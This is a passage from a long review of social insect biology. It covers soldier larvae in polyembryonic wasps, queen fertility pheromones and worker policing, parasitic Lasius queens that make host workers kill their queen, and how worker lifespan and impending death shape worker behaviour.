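Otsuki, Uka and colleagues (2019) dispute that there is a war at all. In *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive*, they argue that the killing also benefits the clone of the males that die. Suppose 2,000 wasps emerge from a caterpillar, m of them male, and each male can mate with L females. If there are too few males, some females go unmated, and if there are too many, the brood has fewer females than it could have had. The best number lies where the males can just mate with all the females:

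m × L = 2,000 − m, so m = 2,000/(L + 1)

The best number of males is about 96 if L is 20 and about 40 if L is 50. These numbers rise slightly if some males die before mating. In broods that the team raised over five years, 2 to 6 per cent of the adults were male, or 40 to 120 out of 2,000, which matches the prediction well. When all mating takes place at the host, a male clone passes on its genes only through the females it mates with there, so the same number of males is best for both sexes.

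The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Otsuki and colleagues assumed the values of L rather than measuring them. If L were 10, the best number would be about 182, well above what they observed. Their argument also depends on males having almost no mating success away from the host. They reason that if one male in a thousand found mates elsewhere, he would have to fertilise a thousand females to make up for the others. They consider his chance of finding an all-female brood extremely low, because more than 60 per cent of broods contain both sexes. But a sizeable minority of broods could still have only one sex, and an all-female brood contains many unmated females. Male larvae also hide in the caterpillar's fat, away from the soldiers. Otsuki and colleagues think this ensures that a few survive, but we would also expect males to hide if they had something to lose by dying.

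It is therefore unsettled how much the male clone loses from the killing. The female soldiers benefit on either account, but only through their relatives.

It is less certain that soldiers adjust their attacks to relatedness. For *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014) bred broods with different degrees of relatedness between brothers and sisters. They placed each soldier in a dish with developing embryos of the opposite sex and watched it for an hour. In 244 trials, female soldiers attacked more often than males, as the conflict theory predicts. But soldiers of both sexes attacked closer relatives more often, the reverse of what the researchers expected and of what an earlier study had found. The researchers suggest that this may be a side effect of how soldiers recognise other species. They tested soldiers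 that emerge late, when the main opponents are rival parasites, whereas soldiers that emerge early mostly attack their own species.

Soldiers also fight rival parasites. *Sexual complementarity between host humoral toxicity and soldier caste* (Uka, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2016) reports that the number of female soldiers increases when another parasite invades the caterpillar. In *Intragenomic conflict over soldier allocation in polyembryonic parasitoid wasps*, Rautiala and Gardner contrast two hypotheses, that soldiers benefit the whole brood and that they serve one sex against the other. The same soldiers could do both. In Japan, male soldiers are also effective fighters, and *Male soldiers are functional in the Japanese strain of a polyembryonic wasp* proposes that soldiers first evolved there as a defence against competing parasites. If so, female soldiers may have begun attacking their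 brothers only later.

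## Chemical signals of fertility and rank

Workers that hold off laying eggs until their queen fails must be able to tell whether she is still fertile, and policing workers must be able to tell who else is. Both rely mostly on smell. A fertile queen gives off a chemical called a queen pheromone, and workers respond to it by not breeding. In honeybees, much of it comes from glands beside the queen's jaws. In many ants, wasps and other bees, it is part of the fertility signal, a body odour that reveals active ovaries. This odour consists mostly of hydrocarbons, waxy chains of carbon and hydrogen that cover the skin and stop the insect from drying out. Chemists name them by length, so C25 has 25 carbon atoms in a row, and 3-MeC31 has 31 with a small side branch on the third.

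### Control or information

Biologists long assumed that the queen's scent forced sterility on workers. In 1993 Laurent Keller and Peter Nonacs argued that the scent more likely signals that a fertile queen is present, and that workers then stop breeding because this serves their own interests. *Effects of juvenile hormone in fertility and fertility-signaling in workers* calls these the queen control hypothesis and the honest signal hypothesis. Under both, the scent lowers workers' fertility, so an experiment that finds this effect does not decide between them.

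If a queen's pheromones control workers against their interests, a worker who stops responding has more young than her nestmates, and her insensitivity spreads. Queens then need stronger or different chemicals, so queen pheromones should change quickly and differ between related species. If the pheromones are instead a signal, a worker who ignores them does worse, and the same chemicals can stay in use for millions of years.

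By the formula for acquiescence given earlier, if the queen mated once, a lone worker gains by ignoring the queen's scent and laying eggs when S > 4q/n. Here S is the survival of workers' eggs relative to the queen's, q is the number of male eggs the queen lays for each one a laying worker lays, and n is the number of workers. If q is 25 and there is no policing, S is 1 and the worker gains in any colony of more than 100 workers. If only 2 per cent of workers' eggs survive policing, she gains only in a colony of more than 5,000. A scent that merely controls workers is therefore most vulnerable to resistance in large colonies without policing. Where policing is effective, obeying the scent is usually in the worker's interest anyway.

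Queens could, in theory, control their workers' reproduction. Olejarz, Veller and Nowak modelled a mutation that lets a queen suppress it. In their model, the mutation always becomes established if it makes the colony more productive, and it can evolve even if it makes the colony less productive. They also derived the conditions under which the mutation withstands mutant workers that have regained the ability to lay male eggs.

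The two views also suggest different responses to dose and circumstance. A controlling chemical should work better in larger amounts, whereas workers may need only a trace of a signal to detect that the queen is alive. Workers responding to a signal should also consider whether the queen is worth working for and how long the colony has left.

### Synthetic queen scents

In 2014 Annette Van Oystaeyen and colleagues tested synthetic versions of queens' hydrocarbons on one species each of ant, wasp and bumblebee. They gave the chemicals to queenless workers, whose ovaries would normally develop, and later dissected them. The table gives the odds that a treated worker was fertile, divided by the odds for an untreated one. A bumblebee worker counted as fertile if her ovaries had not reabsorbed their developing eggs.

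| Species | Workers in each comparison | Odds of being fertile, relative to controls |
|---|---|---|
| Desert ant *Cataglyphis iberica* | 267–282 | C27: 0.11; 3-MeC29: 0.27; C29: 0.38 |
| Common wasp | 1,527–1,830 | 3-MeC29: 0.43; C27: 0.44; C28: 0.54; C29: 0.55 |
| Bumblebee *Bombus terrestris* | 692 | C25: 0.43 |

If 40 per cent of untreated workers were fertile, an odds ratio of 0.44 would mean that about 23 per cent of treated workers were fertile. A fourth hydrocarbon had no clear effect on the ants, nor did four other chemicals typical of fertile bumblebees have a clear effect on the bumblebees. The bumblebee result was the least certain because the workers, though numerous, came from only four colonies per treatment.

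*Bumblebee size polymorphism and worker response to queen pheromone* (Holman, 2014) repeated the bumblebee test with ten larger colonies of about 300 workers. Holman removed the queens, then dripped C25 onto the nest lining of five colonies and plain solvent onto the lining of the other five, every day for two weeks. The daily dose was about a hundredth of the amount on a queen, while the original experiment had used about twice the amount on a queen. Holman then dissected 502 workers without knowing which treatment they had received. Most had no developing eggs, but after adjusting for body size, the treated workers had about a third as many developing eggs as the controls. Holman co-authored the original study but took no part in its bumblebee experiment.

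In 2015, however, Etya Amsalem and colleagues reported that none of three chemicals, C23, C25 and C27, reduced worker reproduction in a related bumblebee, *Bombus impatiens*. They had given each chemical at two doses to groups of three workers. Holman, van Zweden and colleagues (2017) disputed this finding in *Conserved queen pheromones in bumblebees*. They pointed out that the experiment averaged fewer than 14 groups per treatment, that some colonies had supplied far more bees to some treatments than to others, and that the lower dose was about a ten-thousandth of what a queen carries. In their reanalysis, groups given the higher dose of C25 laid half as many eggs as controls and took 55 per cent longer to start laying.

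That result held only for "experienced" workers, which had spent longer in a nest with a queen. In the egg counts that Holman compiled for a later analysis, the younger "naive" workers laid about 40 per cent fewer eggs at the lower dose of C25 but no fewer at the higher one. The lower dose of C27 seemed to raise egg-laying by experienced workers. This pattern looks partly like noise, and the critics were also defending their own earlier finding.

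The two teams disagreed mainly about what the data meant. Amsalem's team found that all three hydrocarbons made workers reabsorb more eggs, the same effect as in the original experiment. Amsalem told Penn State that C25 increased reabsorption but had no other effects. In *B. impatiens*, however, workers that reabsorb eggs also tend to lay slightly more of them, so reabsorption is a poor measure of sterility. Holman's count of developing eggs avoids this problem, but it was done in a different species.

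In *Queen pheromones and reproductive division of labor*, a meta-analysis of 55 experiments on 16 species, Holman (2018) concluded that fertility-related chemicals cause sterility almost universally and that the negative results are best explained as false negatives. The average effect in bumblebees was so small that an experiment would need about 930 bees per treatment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, compared with 23 for honeybees.

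Some of the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Researchers stated that they had worked blind, without knowing which insects had received which treatment, in only 17 of the 55 experiments. The other 38, which Holman assumed were not blind, found much stronger effects. These included 24 of the 25 honeybee experiments, though the one blind honeybee experiment also found an effect. Chemicals linked to fertility did only slightly better than other chemicals, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). It became clearer when Holman excluded the most erratic honeybee figures. For bumblebees, the average effect was significant only when airborne odours and the four ineffective chemicals from the original study were excluded, a choice made after seeing the data.

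Later work also suggests that context matters. *Bumble bee queen pheromones are context-dependent* (2021) reports that the chemicals on a queen's body inhibited workers only if the workers could also see her and had her brood with them. *Chemical communication is not sufficient to explain reproductive inhibition in the bumblebee* had already found that scent alone did not explain why *B. impatiens* workers refrain from reproducing. Queen hydrocarbons probably do reduce fertility in ants and wasps, but in bumblebees they seem to be one weak influence among several.

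### Whose interests the response serves

The strongest support for the signal view comes from the age of the chemicals. Van Oystaeyen and colleagues compared 64 species of ants, bees and wasps and found that the chemicals linked to fertility were most often hydrocarbons without double bonds. They inferred that these hydrocarbons were already linked to fertility in a solitary ancestor about 145 million years ago, before any of these insects had workers. Queens would then have inherited an odour that accompanied egg-laying, and workers could have evolved to respond to it. This is hard to reconcile with a long arms race between queens and workers.

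Workers also seem to respond to a queen's usefulness. In a 2013 honeybee experiment by Peso and colleagues, included in Holman's meta-analysis, artificially inseminated queens cut the odds that workers had active ovaries to about 16% of the control value, and naturally mated queens to about 49%. Unmated egg-laying queens had no clear effect. An unmated queen can produce only sons, so a colony that relies on her will soon run out of workers. The experiment used live queens, so differences in their behaviour as well as their scent may have affected the results.

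Bumblebee workers time their reproduction to the stage of the colony. Ten days after emerging, 40 per cent of workers living with a fertile queen can lay eggs, according to *Nest wax triggers worker reproduction in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris*. Workers without a queen reach a similar stage within six days, so the queen slows the development of workers' ovaries but does not prevent it. Early in the season, workers living with a queen reabsorb their ripe eggs instead of laying them. Later, when the colony has enough workers to raise males and new queens, they start to compete to reproduce.

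The scent of the nest's wax helps workers judge when to start competing. It changes as more workers, and more fertile ones, rub off on the wax. The researchers put newly emerged workers with a queen from a young colony and gave some groups wax from an older colony in which workers were already competing. The workers given this wax began to compete too, although their queen and group size were typical of a young colony. Each treatment had only five groups, but the result is consistent with workers combining several sources of information. Holman's experiment supports this interpretation. Workers from large colonies still responded to C25, so a loss of sensitivity to the queen's scent cannot explain why they start to lay.

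The effect of dose is less informative. In a honeybee experiment by Hoover and colleagues, a thousandth of a queen's supply of gland scent reduced the odds that a worker had active ovaries about sevenfold, and a tenth of her supply reduced them about seventeenfold. A hundred times as much scent only slightly more than doubled the effect. The scent could produce this pattern either as a signal of the queen's presence or as a very potent drug.

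The honeybee fits the signal view less neatly in other ways. The main ingredient of the queen's gland scent is an acid called 9-ODA, which suppresses workers' ovaries by itself. *New insights into honey bee (Apis mellifera) pheromone communication* reports an experiment in which researchers removed these glands from queens, leaving no detectable 9-ODA. Among 1,100 workers, those living with a glandless queen had ovaries as inactive as those living with an intact queen, and much less active than those with no queen. The queen must therefore have other means of inhibiting workers' ovaries. An arms race could produce several inhibiting chemicals, with queens adding new ones as workers became resistant to the old ones. But the chemicals could also be parts of one signal, each making the others more reliable.

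The queen's pheromone also affects learning. Vergoz, Schreurs and Mercer reported in *Queen pheromone blocks aversive learning in young worker bees* (2007) that young bees exposed to it failed to learn to associate an odour with an electric shock, though they could still learn to associate one with a reward. The researchers suggested that this keeps young workers close to the queen by preventing them from developing an aversion to her smell.

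A signal that only conveys the queen's fertility should not need to impair workers' learning, so this effect looks more like manipulation. It may still do workers little harm, because young bees work inside the hive, where they face fewer dangers than foragers, and tending the queen helps raise their own sisters. To show that the effect goes against workers' interests, an experiment would have to find that workers who escaped it passed on more of their genes.

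One ingredient of the honeybee queen's scent, homovanillyl alcohol (HVA), may both inform workers and manipulate them. HVA resembles dopamine, a brain chemical that insects use in learning from punishment, so it could alter the brains of the bees that smell it. *Differences in honeybee queen pheromones revealed by LC-MS/MS* measured eight components of the scent and found that HVA was correlated with the mass of the queen's ovaries, so it could also carry information about her fertility. For most species, though, the signal view fits the evidence better.

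### How police recognise eggs and layers

The chemicals that signal a queen's fertility also help workers police one another's egg-laying. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* (Oi, Brown and colleagues, 2020) explains that common wasp queens use fertility-linked hydrocarbons both to suppress workers' reproduction and to mark their own eggs. Workers can then destroy unmarked eggs without having seen who laid them.

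The carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus* has a similar system. About half of the hydrocarbons on an established queen's body are linked to fertility, and her eggs have a similar coating, which workers' eggs mostly lack. When researchers coated workers' eggs with queen hydrocarbons, other workers destroyed fewer of them, which is good evidence that the coating itself protects eggs. The queen's eggs can also carry her signal to workers that never meet her. In a 2004 experiment by Endler and colleagues, groups of workers without a queen were less likely to lay eggs if they had queen-laid eggs in the nest.

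*Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports an experiment in which researchers gave colonies of this species eggs from different sources. The table shows the median share of eggs that remained after 24 hours, with 15 trials for each combination.

| Eggs laid by | Small colonies (60–80 workers) | Large colonies (over 1,000 workers) |
|---|---|---|
| The colony's own queen | 100% | 100% |
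| Another established queen | 100% | 60% |
| Workers from another colony | 90% | 0% |

The ants in small colonies attacked workers from other colonies in 29 of 30 trials, so a poor sense of smell alone does not explain their tolerance. Their queen's eggs explain some of it. The amount of fertility-linked hydrocarbon on a queen and her eggs rises with her rate of laying, and a new queen lays very few eggs. The most prominent of these hydrocarbons made up 11 per cent of the coating on eggs from queens of large colonies, but was typically absent from the eggs of new queens and workers. If workers in a small colony ate every egg without this hydrocarbon, they would eat their own queen's eggs too.

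Young colonies may also have little need for policing, because they are the most likely to die and are harmed most by losing a worker's labour. The researchers found no sign that workers in small colonies were breeding, though their data on the workers' ovaries were unpublished. If these workers do remain sterile, that also counts against queen control in these ants, because their queen does not yet produce much of the fertility signal.

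Workers in large colonies also use the mark to judge queens. They attacked a foreign queen from another large colony in only two of nine trials, but attacked a new queen from a small colony in all nine. A strong fertility signal seems to matter more to these workers than whether a queen is foreign. Workers in small colonies attacked both kinds of queen every time.

Workers need a different cue to attack an egg-laying adult, because they have to recognise the layer herself. *The origin and evolution of queen and fertility signals in Corbiculate bees* reports that in two ant species, laying workers produce alkenes, hydrocarbons with a double bond, and that other workers recognise them by these compounds and attack them.

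In a 2009 experiment, Smith, Hölldobler and Liebig tested whether such an odour is enough to provoke an attack. They painted sterile workers of the ant *Aphaenogaster cockerelli* with a synthetic hydrocarbon typical of fertile ants. In colonies with a queen, nestmates attacked the painted workers, even though those workers had laid no eggs. In colonies without a queen, where workers had begun to breed, the paint provoked no such attacks. The attackers were therefore responding to the odour rather than to egg-laying, and only when the colony had a queen. Their attacks on sterile workers suggest that, in nature, the odour rarely appears on workers that are not fertile.

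### Marking a challenger

In the queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, the breeding female is the top-ranking worker, or alpha, and she can direct punishment at a particular rival (Monnin et al., 2002). When another high-ranking worker challenges her, the alpha smears the challenger with a secretion from a gland near her own sting. Low-ranking workers then seize the marked ant and hold her down, sometimes for days. The challenger often loses her rank, and the alpha keeps her position without having to fight.

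Low-ranking workers have reasons to cooperate. If the alpha is their mother and mated once, they are related to her offspring by 0.5 on average, but to a full sister's offspring by only 0.375. They also have little chance of becoming the alpha, so they lose little by defending her. A challenger, who might gain the breeding position, has much more reason to resist.

A fertility odour reveals something about the body that produces it, whereas the alpha applies this mark to another ant to identify her as a threat. The alpha could presumably mark a harmless worker, but she would lose that worker's labour and gain nothing. The mark can therefore stay reliable as long as only the alpha can apply it.

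### Why the signals stay honest

A laying worker would benefit from suppressing the fertility odour on her body, to escape attack, or from putting the queen's odour on her eggs, to keep others from eating them. These two deceptions conflict to some extent. If her eggs are coated with the same chemicals as her body, a worker who makes enough of them to disguise her eggs may also reveal that she is fertile. This risk would deter her only in species whose workers attack layers, and *C. floridanus* workers police eggs but not adults.

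The best-supported explanation for the signals' honesty is that the same hormone controls both fertility and its odour. In *Hormonal pleiotropy helps maintain queen signal honesty in a highly eusocial wasp*, Oliveira, Vollet-Neto and colleagues (2017) treated common wasp workers with methoprene, which mimics juvenile hormone. The workers developed a queen-like odour and overproduced known queen pheromones. Common wasp queens have much more juvenile hormone than workers. A worker whose hormone level rises as she becomes fertile would therefore start to smell fertile. Smith and colleagues favoured a similar explanation for the ants they studied, since cheaters would gain by suppressing the odour but apparently do not.

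Deception is harder, but still possible, when the same hormone affects both odour and the ovaries. A mutation that acts later in the chemical pathway could change the odour without affecting the ovaries. The two are no longer linked in Cape honeybees, whose eggs escape policing in the colonies they invade.

A fertility signal may also be harder to fake if it takes a lot of resources to make. *Queen pheromones* (Holman, 2010) reviews work on 3-MeC31, the queen pheromone of the black garden ant *Lasius niger*. More fertile queens carry more of it, and queens produce less after researchers provoke their immune systems. A sick queen may therefore be unable to keep up a strong signal. The drop does not prove that the chemical takes a lot of resources to make, since illness might reduce both egg-laying and odour through a shared hormone.

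Punishment, the third possibility, works differently for workers and queens. In a colony with a queen, a sterile worker who smelled fertile would be attacked, as the painted ants were, so she has nothing to gain by faking the signal. But when a black garden ant colony has surplus queens, workers are more likely to kill those with little 3-MeC31. Queens therefore have a strong reason to exaggerate the signal. Punishment alone would not stop them unless workers could check the signal against the number of eggs, so queens' honesty probably depends more on physiology.

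### Killing the queen on a false cue

Some parasitic ants exploit these defences without producing a false fertility signal. In 2025 Taku Shimada, Yuji Tanaka and Keizo Takasuka described how newly mated queens of two *Lasius* species take over other ants' colonies by making the workers kill their own mother. Shimada and Tanaka, both amateur ant keepers, observed this in captive colonies.

The parasite first has to pass as a member of the colony. In Kyushu University's *Parasitic matricide, ants chemically compel host workers to kill their own queen* (2025), the keepers housed her overnight with a few host workers and cocoons, and she acquired their scent. She then approached the host queen and sprayed fluid from her own abdomen onto her. The workers attacked their queen until she died, then accepted the parasite, who began to lay eggs.

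The two parasites differed in how much they sprayed. Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide* reports that a *Lasius orientalis* queen sprayed the host queen 16 times in 20 hours, and that the workers took four days to kill their queen. A *Lasius umbratus* queen needed only two sprays, and the host queen died within half a day. These times come from individual takeovers and may not be typical.

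The fluid is probably formic acid, which many ants use for defence and recognise as a sign of danger. Takasuka told Live Science that it wipes out the queen's odour, so the workers suddenly see the ant they most want to protect as a threat. This explanation combines two possible causes, the loss of the queen's signal and the addition of an alarm signal. Nobody has tested whether synthetic formic acid alone is enough. Spraying ordinary workers as well as queens would help separate the two causes, because a worker has no queen odour to lose.

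Whatever the chemistry, the *Lasius* host workers act against their own interests and benefit the intruder when they kill their mother. Her death ends the supply of sisters and brothers, and the parasite's young are not their relatives. Workers can benefit from killing a queen when no parasite is involved. Giehr and Heinze (2021), in *Queen execution in a monogynous ant*, observed *Temnothorax* workers driving out or killing their queens soon after winter. The colonies lost workers and brood, but the surviving workers produced sons over several years.

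The parasite also avoids a dangerous fight with the host queen. Christine Johnson, a behavioural ecologist who was not involved in the work, told Science News that parasitic ants usually kill the host queen themselves. She added that workers who accept a new queen will not necessarily raise her young.

The method seems to have evolved twice. In the Myrmecological News Blog interview *Ant keepers contribute to the science of colony foundation by parasitic Lasius* (2026), Takasuka said that social parasitism arose separately in the two species, while *Lasius reginae*, from the same parasitic group as *L. umbratus*, throttles the host queen directly. About 20 years ago, Shimada first saw workers kill their queen after an *L. umbratus* intrusion. But live parasites are hard to obtain, and for most ants that take over colonies this way, nobody knows how the host queen dies.

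## Short lives, old workers and the end of the colony

Most workers die long before their queen, so they have less time to breed. Short lives might therefore help to prevent defection, but there is almost no evidence that they evolved for this purpose. Workers take more risks for their colony when they have little time left to live, but they are more inclined to breed for themselves when the colony is nearing its end.

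### How long queens and workers live

Honeybee queens can live for five or six years, while workers live for a few weeks in summer or several months in winter (Čapková Frydrychová, 2026, *Honeybee aging as an emergent property of a self-organizing dissipative system*). Termite kings and queens can live for 20 years, and their workers for weeks to months (*Transcriptomic evidence that insulin signalling pathway regulates the ageing of subterranean termite castes*). German wasp workers live for about two weeks, which *Temporal Polyethism and Worker Specialization in the Wasp, Vespula germanica* treats as a minimum because some old workers may have escaped notice.

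In 1997 Laurent Keller and Michel Genoud compared ant queens of 51 species with 81 species of solitary insects. The queens lived about 100 times as long, averaging 10 years against about five weeks. *The pace and shape of ant ageing* (Jaimes-Nino and Oettler, 2025) re-examined the evidence and found much of it unreliable. Scientists have often cited a black garden ant queen that supposedly lived for almost 29 years. Her keeper wrote that he caught her in August 1931 and kept her for 28¾ years, until April 1950, but those dates are less than 19 years apart.

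In a study that followed 112 colonies of the harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex occidentalis*, queens lived for about 16 years on average and the oldest reached 42. How much longer queens live than workers is less well documented. When Jaimes-Nino and Oettler kept only one species per genus, and only species with data on several queens and several workers, only three ant species remained. Queens lived four times as long as workers in two of them and about as long as workers in the third, *Cardiocondyla obscurior*.

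### Why workers die sooner

Keller and Genoud explained the long lives of queens by the safety of the nest. If foraging kills 5 per cent of foragers each day, fewer than 5 in 100 will still be alive after 60 days. A mutation that harms them at that age therefore does little damage to the colony, and selection against it is weak. A queen who stays in the nest is much more likely to reach old age, so selection against mutations that would harm her then is stronger. Protected breeders should therefore evolve to age more slowly than exposed workers.

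Danger outside the nest may matter less than this suggests. Kreider, Pen and Kramer (2021), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy and the evolution of extraordinary lifespans in eusocial organisms*, simulated 1,000 colonies, each with one queen and sterile workers. Queens and workers began with the same chance of survival at every age. Over a million time steps, workers evolved much shorter lives than queens, even when foraging carried no risk, because a colony can replace lost workers but cannot survive the loss of its queen. The queen also has to live through the colony's early growth before she produces any new queens or males, so selection on her survival stays at full strength until then.

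Short lives might also save resources for the colony. *Life Span Evolution in Eusocial Workers* (Kramer and Schaible, 2013) points out that the resources a colony uses to make a worker durable are wasted if a predator eats her in her first week outside. Where foraging is dangerous, a colony may do better to raise more workers that each need fewer resources and wear out sooner.

Neither model needs short lives to prevent defection, because both assume that workers do not breed. A short life would probably not restrain workers much anyway. If a worker lives half as long, she can lay only half as many eggs, but the colony also loses only half as much labour when she lays instead of working, so her choice stays the same. A short life would prevent laying only if workers died before their ovaries were ready. Bumblebee workers need at least 7 days to develop their ovaries, and in one set of laboratory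 colonies they lived for a median of 46 days.

If short lives had evolved to stop workers from breeding, we would expect workers to live the shortest lives in species where they can breed. But Kreider and colleagues say the lifespan gap between queens and workers is largest in species with one queen and sterile workers. *C. obscurior* fits this idea better, since its sterile workers live as long as its queens, but those queens live only about half a year. Most of the lifespan data are too poor for comparisons between species to settle the question. Experiments on workers that start to breed are more informative.

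### Breeders that live longer

In the ant *Harpegnathos saltator*, workers that become breeders after the queen's death live for a median of about 1,100 days, five times as long as ordinary workers, according to *Insulin signaling in the long-lived reproductive caste of ants*. A worker's life lengthens when she becomes a breeder, so the short lifespan of ordinary workers is not a fixed limit on how long she could breed.

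These ants win their position in duels, so they might be stronger ants that would have lived longer anyway. The breeders that policing turned back into workers are evidence against this, because they had also won their duels but lived hardly any longer than the other workers. If they had been stronger from the start, they should have outlived their nestmates even under the stress of policing.

The researchers also looked for a mechanism. In most animals, the insulin signals that promote egg production also speed up ageing. *Harpegnathos* breeders make more insulin in the brain than workers do, but their ovaries also make more of a protein that blocks insulin. In the breeders' fat body (an organ similar to the liver), the part of the insulin pathway that supports egg-laying is highly active, while the part associated with faster ageing is less active than in workers. The researchers think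 the blocking protein causes this difference. Their injection experiments show that insulin promotes egg development, but they do not show that the protein lengthens life.

In bumblebees, strength does seem to explain why breeders live longer. Blacher, Huggins and Bourke (2017), in *Evolution of ageing, costs of reproduction and the fecundity–longevity trade-off*, first studied *Bombus terrestris* workers in whole colonies. At any given time, workers with active ovaries had about a third of other workers' risk of dying. The team then placed randomly chosen workers with two sisters each. Some got younger sisters, whom they could dominate, so they tended to become the egg-layers. Others got older sisters that had already established who ranked higher, which made breeding less likely. The workers given younger sisters had a risk of dying about 47 per cent higher than those given older ones.

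The second result was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that breeding shortens a bumblebee worker's life, and that the workers that breed in whole colonies are strong enough to live longer anyway. Breeding thus affects the body differently in *Harpegnathos* and the bumblebee, but in both species, workers that breed in ordinary colonies live at least as long as those that do not.

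Workers' lifespans can also change for reasons other than breeding. According to Čapková Frydrychová, the onset of foraging predicts a honeybee's death better than her age does. If a colony loses its younger bees, some foragers return to work inside the hive and age more slowly again. *Extreme lifespan extension in tapeworm-infected ant workers* describes a similar change in some ants, whose workers live much longer when infected with tapeworms.

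### Risky work for old workers

Workers usually start with jobs inside the nest and move on to dangerous ones outside. A German wasp begins foraging by the end of her first week as an adult. This order reduces the labour a colony loses when workers die. If a task carries a 10 per cent risk of death, the colony loses four days of labour on average by sending a worker with 40 days of work left, but half a day by sending one with 5 days left.

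Experiments suggest that workers respond to how much time they have left as well as to their age. *Increased Risk Proneness or Social Withdrawal?* describes several experiments in which researchers shortened workers' lives with carbon dioxide, injuries or parasites. Ants and honeybees treated in these ways started foraging earlier, and the ants were more willing to forage under risky conditions. In *Age and attitude*, honeybees with shortened lives responded more readily to unfamiliar odours that might mean food than bees with longer lives ahead of them did. All the treatments also harmed the insects, so workers may be reacting to their poor condition rather than to how long they have left, but under either explanation the weakest workers take the risks.

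Nestmates also do less for a worker who will soon die. Antlions are insect larvae that trap ants in sand pits, and other ants sometimes try to pull the victim free. Miler (2016), in *Moribund Ants Do Not Call for Help*, found that when the victim had a short life expectancy, other ants rescued it less often, took longer to begin and gave up sooner.

Hamilton's rule explains this pattern. A worker who risks her life could lose any young she might still have and any help she might still give her relatives. If she has little future, that loss, C, is small, and even a modest benefit to her relatives is enough. In a more extreme case, females of the gall-forming aphid *Quadrartus yoshinomiyai* sacrifice themselves to defend the colony after they have finished breeding, according to *Reproductive Cessation and Post-Reproductive Lifespan in Honeybee Workers*.

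### Dying away from the nest

A dying worker can still harm her relatives if she is infectious. *Moribund Ants Leave Their Nests to Die in Social Isolation* (Heinze and Walter, 2010) examines how *Temnothorax* ants deal with this danger. Dying workers left the nest and broke off contact with other ants, whatever was killing them, according to *Ants die alone, protecting their nest mates from infection* (2010). Some were dying of carbon dioxide poisoning, so a parasite steering its host cannot be the whole explanation. The poisoned ants had no infection to pass on, but disease is a common cause of death in nature, so a worker that always leaves when she is dying will usually protect others. Poisoned ants that the researchers kept in the nest lived longer than those that got out, as National Geographic's *terminally ill ants choose to die alone* reports.

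*Queens stay, workers leave* (Giehr and Heinze, 2018) describes an experiment that exposed *Temnothorax crassispinus* ants to a deadly fungus, which killed 158 of 196 workers and 6 of 8 queens. All 158 workers left the nest before they died, while all six queens stayed.

A simple comparison helps to explain the difference. Let p be the chance that an infected ant recovers, V the value of her future life to her genes, and D the harm she does by staying. (V and D both count young, weighted by relatedness.) She should leave if

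D > pV

Workers and queens died at similar rates, so p was probably similar for both when they first fell ill. But V is far larger for a colony's only queen than for one worker among many. This difference explains why a queen should stay while she might recover, but it explains less well why she stays once she is certain to die. Perhaps she cannot tell that she is dying, or perhaps there is less left to protect, since her workers can produce only sons after her death.

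Infected workers that laid eggs also left the nest, although Giehr and Heinze had expected them to stay, as queens do. The researchers dissected workers that had died outside and found developing eggs in 27 per cent of them. By leaving, an egg-laying worker also protects the sons she has already produced. Egg-laying fell after the infection, and in queenless colonies it recovered only when most of the infected workers had died, so infected ants were not using their last days to lay as many eggs as possible.

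A pupa sealed in a cocoon cannot leave, but it can get other ants to destroy it. Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, infected pupae of the ant *Lasius neglectus* with the same fungus. Workers of this species open the cocoons of fatally infected pupae, then bite and disinfect the pupae before the fungus can spread. The study tested whether the workers were detecting a side effect of the disease or the pupae were actively signalling that they were ill.

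The team kept infected and healthy pupae either alone or with two workers. Ants exchange skin hydrocarbons by touch, so the team first fed the workers sugar containing a heavy form of carbon to distinguish their hydrocarbons from those of the pupae. Two hydrocarbons increased only in infected worker pupae that had workers with them, but the pupae's immune genes became more active after infection whether or not workers were present. The pupae produce the odour only when there are workers to respond, so it is more than a by-product of the immune response.

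The odour also seems to be enough to trigger the destruction. Workers opened more cocoons when the team coated healthy pupae with extract from signalling pupae than when the extract came from non-signalling pupae. The difference was barely significant for worker pupae (p = 0.0496 on a one-sided test) but clearer for queen pupae.

Infected queen pupae gave no such signal, but Dawson and colleagues found that they were controlling the infection. The amount of fungus in them peaked and then fell almost threefold, while in worker pupae it kept rising. The queen pupae's failure to signal therefore need not have been selfish. A young queen has far more to lose than a worker, which might make her less willing to die for the colony. A better test of this would be whether a queen pupa signals when she can't control the infection, which nobody yet knows.

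### When the colony has little time left

In all these cases, a worker with a short future helps a colony with a longer one. If the colony is also about to end, her help can add fewer young, so B in Hamilton's rule shrinks and breeding for herself becomes more attractive by comparison. Honeybee colonies reach this point when they lose their queen for good, and bumblebee colonies reach it at the end of the single season they last.

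*Nest wax triggers worker reproduction in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris* explains that bumblebee workers gain by waiting to lay eggs until the workforce is large, because they can then lay without reducing the number of new queens the colony raises. In the study's laboratory colonies, workers began to lay about 31 days after the first of them emerged. Workers and the queen then eat each other's eggs and attack each other, and workers sometimes kill the queen.

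The colony's stage seems to affect whether workers lay eggs more than their own age does. When researchers move egg-laying workers from a colony at this late stage to one with more of its season ahead, the workers become sterile again.

Whether workers gain by killing the queen depends on what she would still produce. Suppose she mated once and would still lay some eggs, of which a share f would become new queens and the rest males. To a worker, each of these young is worth, on average,

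0.75f + 0.25(1 − f) = 0.25 + 0.5f

If the queen dies and workers lay as many eggs as she would have, all the eggs become males. A sister's son is worth 0.375 to a worker, so one who lays no eggs herself gains from the queen's death if f is below a quarter. If all the males are her own sons, worth 0.5 each, she gains if f is below a half. These thresholds assume that males and new queens are equally valuable to the colony's genetic future. They also assume that the colony needs no more workers, so they apply only late in the season.

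Workers may have few sons even when restraint breaks down. In *B. terrestris* colonies with a queen, 38 per cent of workers laid eggs, but fewer than 5 per cent of the males were workers' sons, according to *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* (Huth-Schwarz, León and colleagues, 2011). In three colonies that earlier researchers had watched closely, 13 per cent of workers laid eggs, and the queen ate almost all of those eggs.

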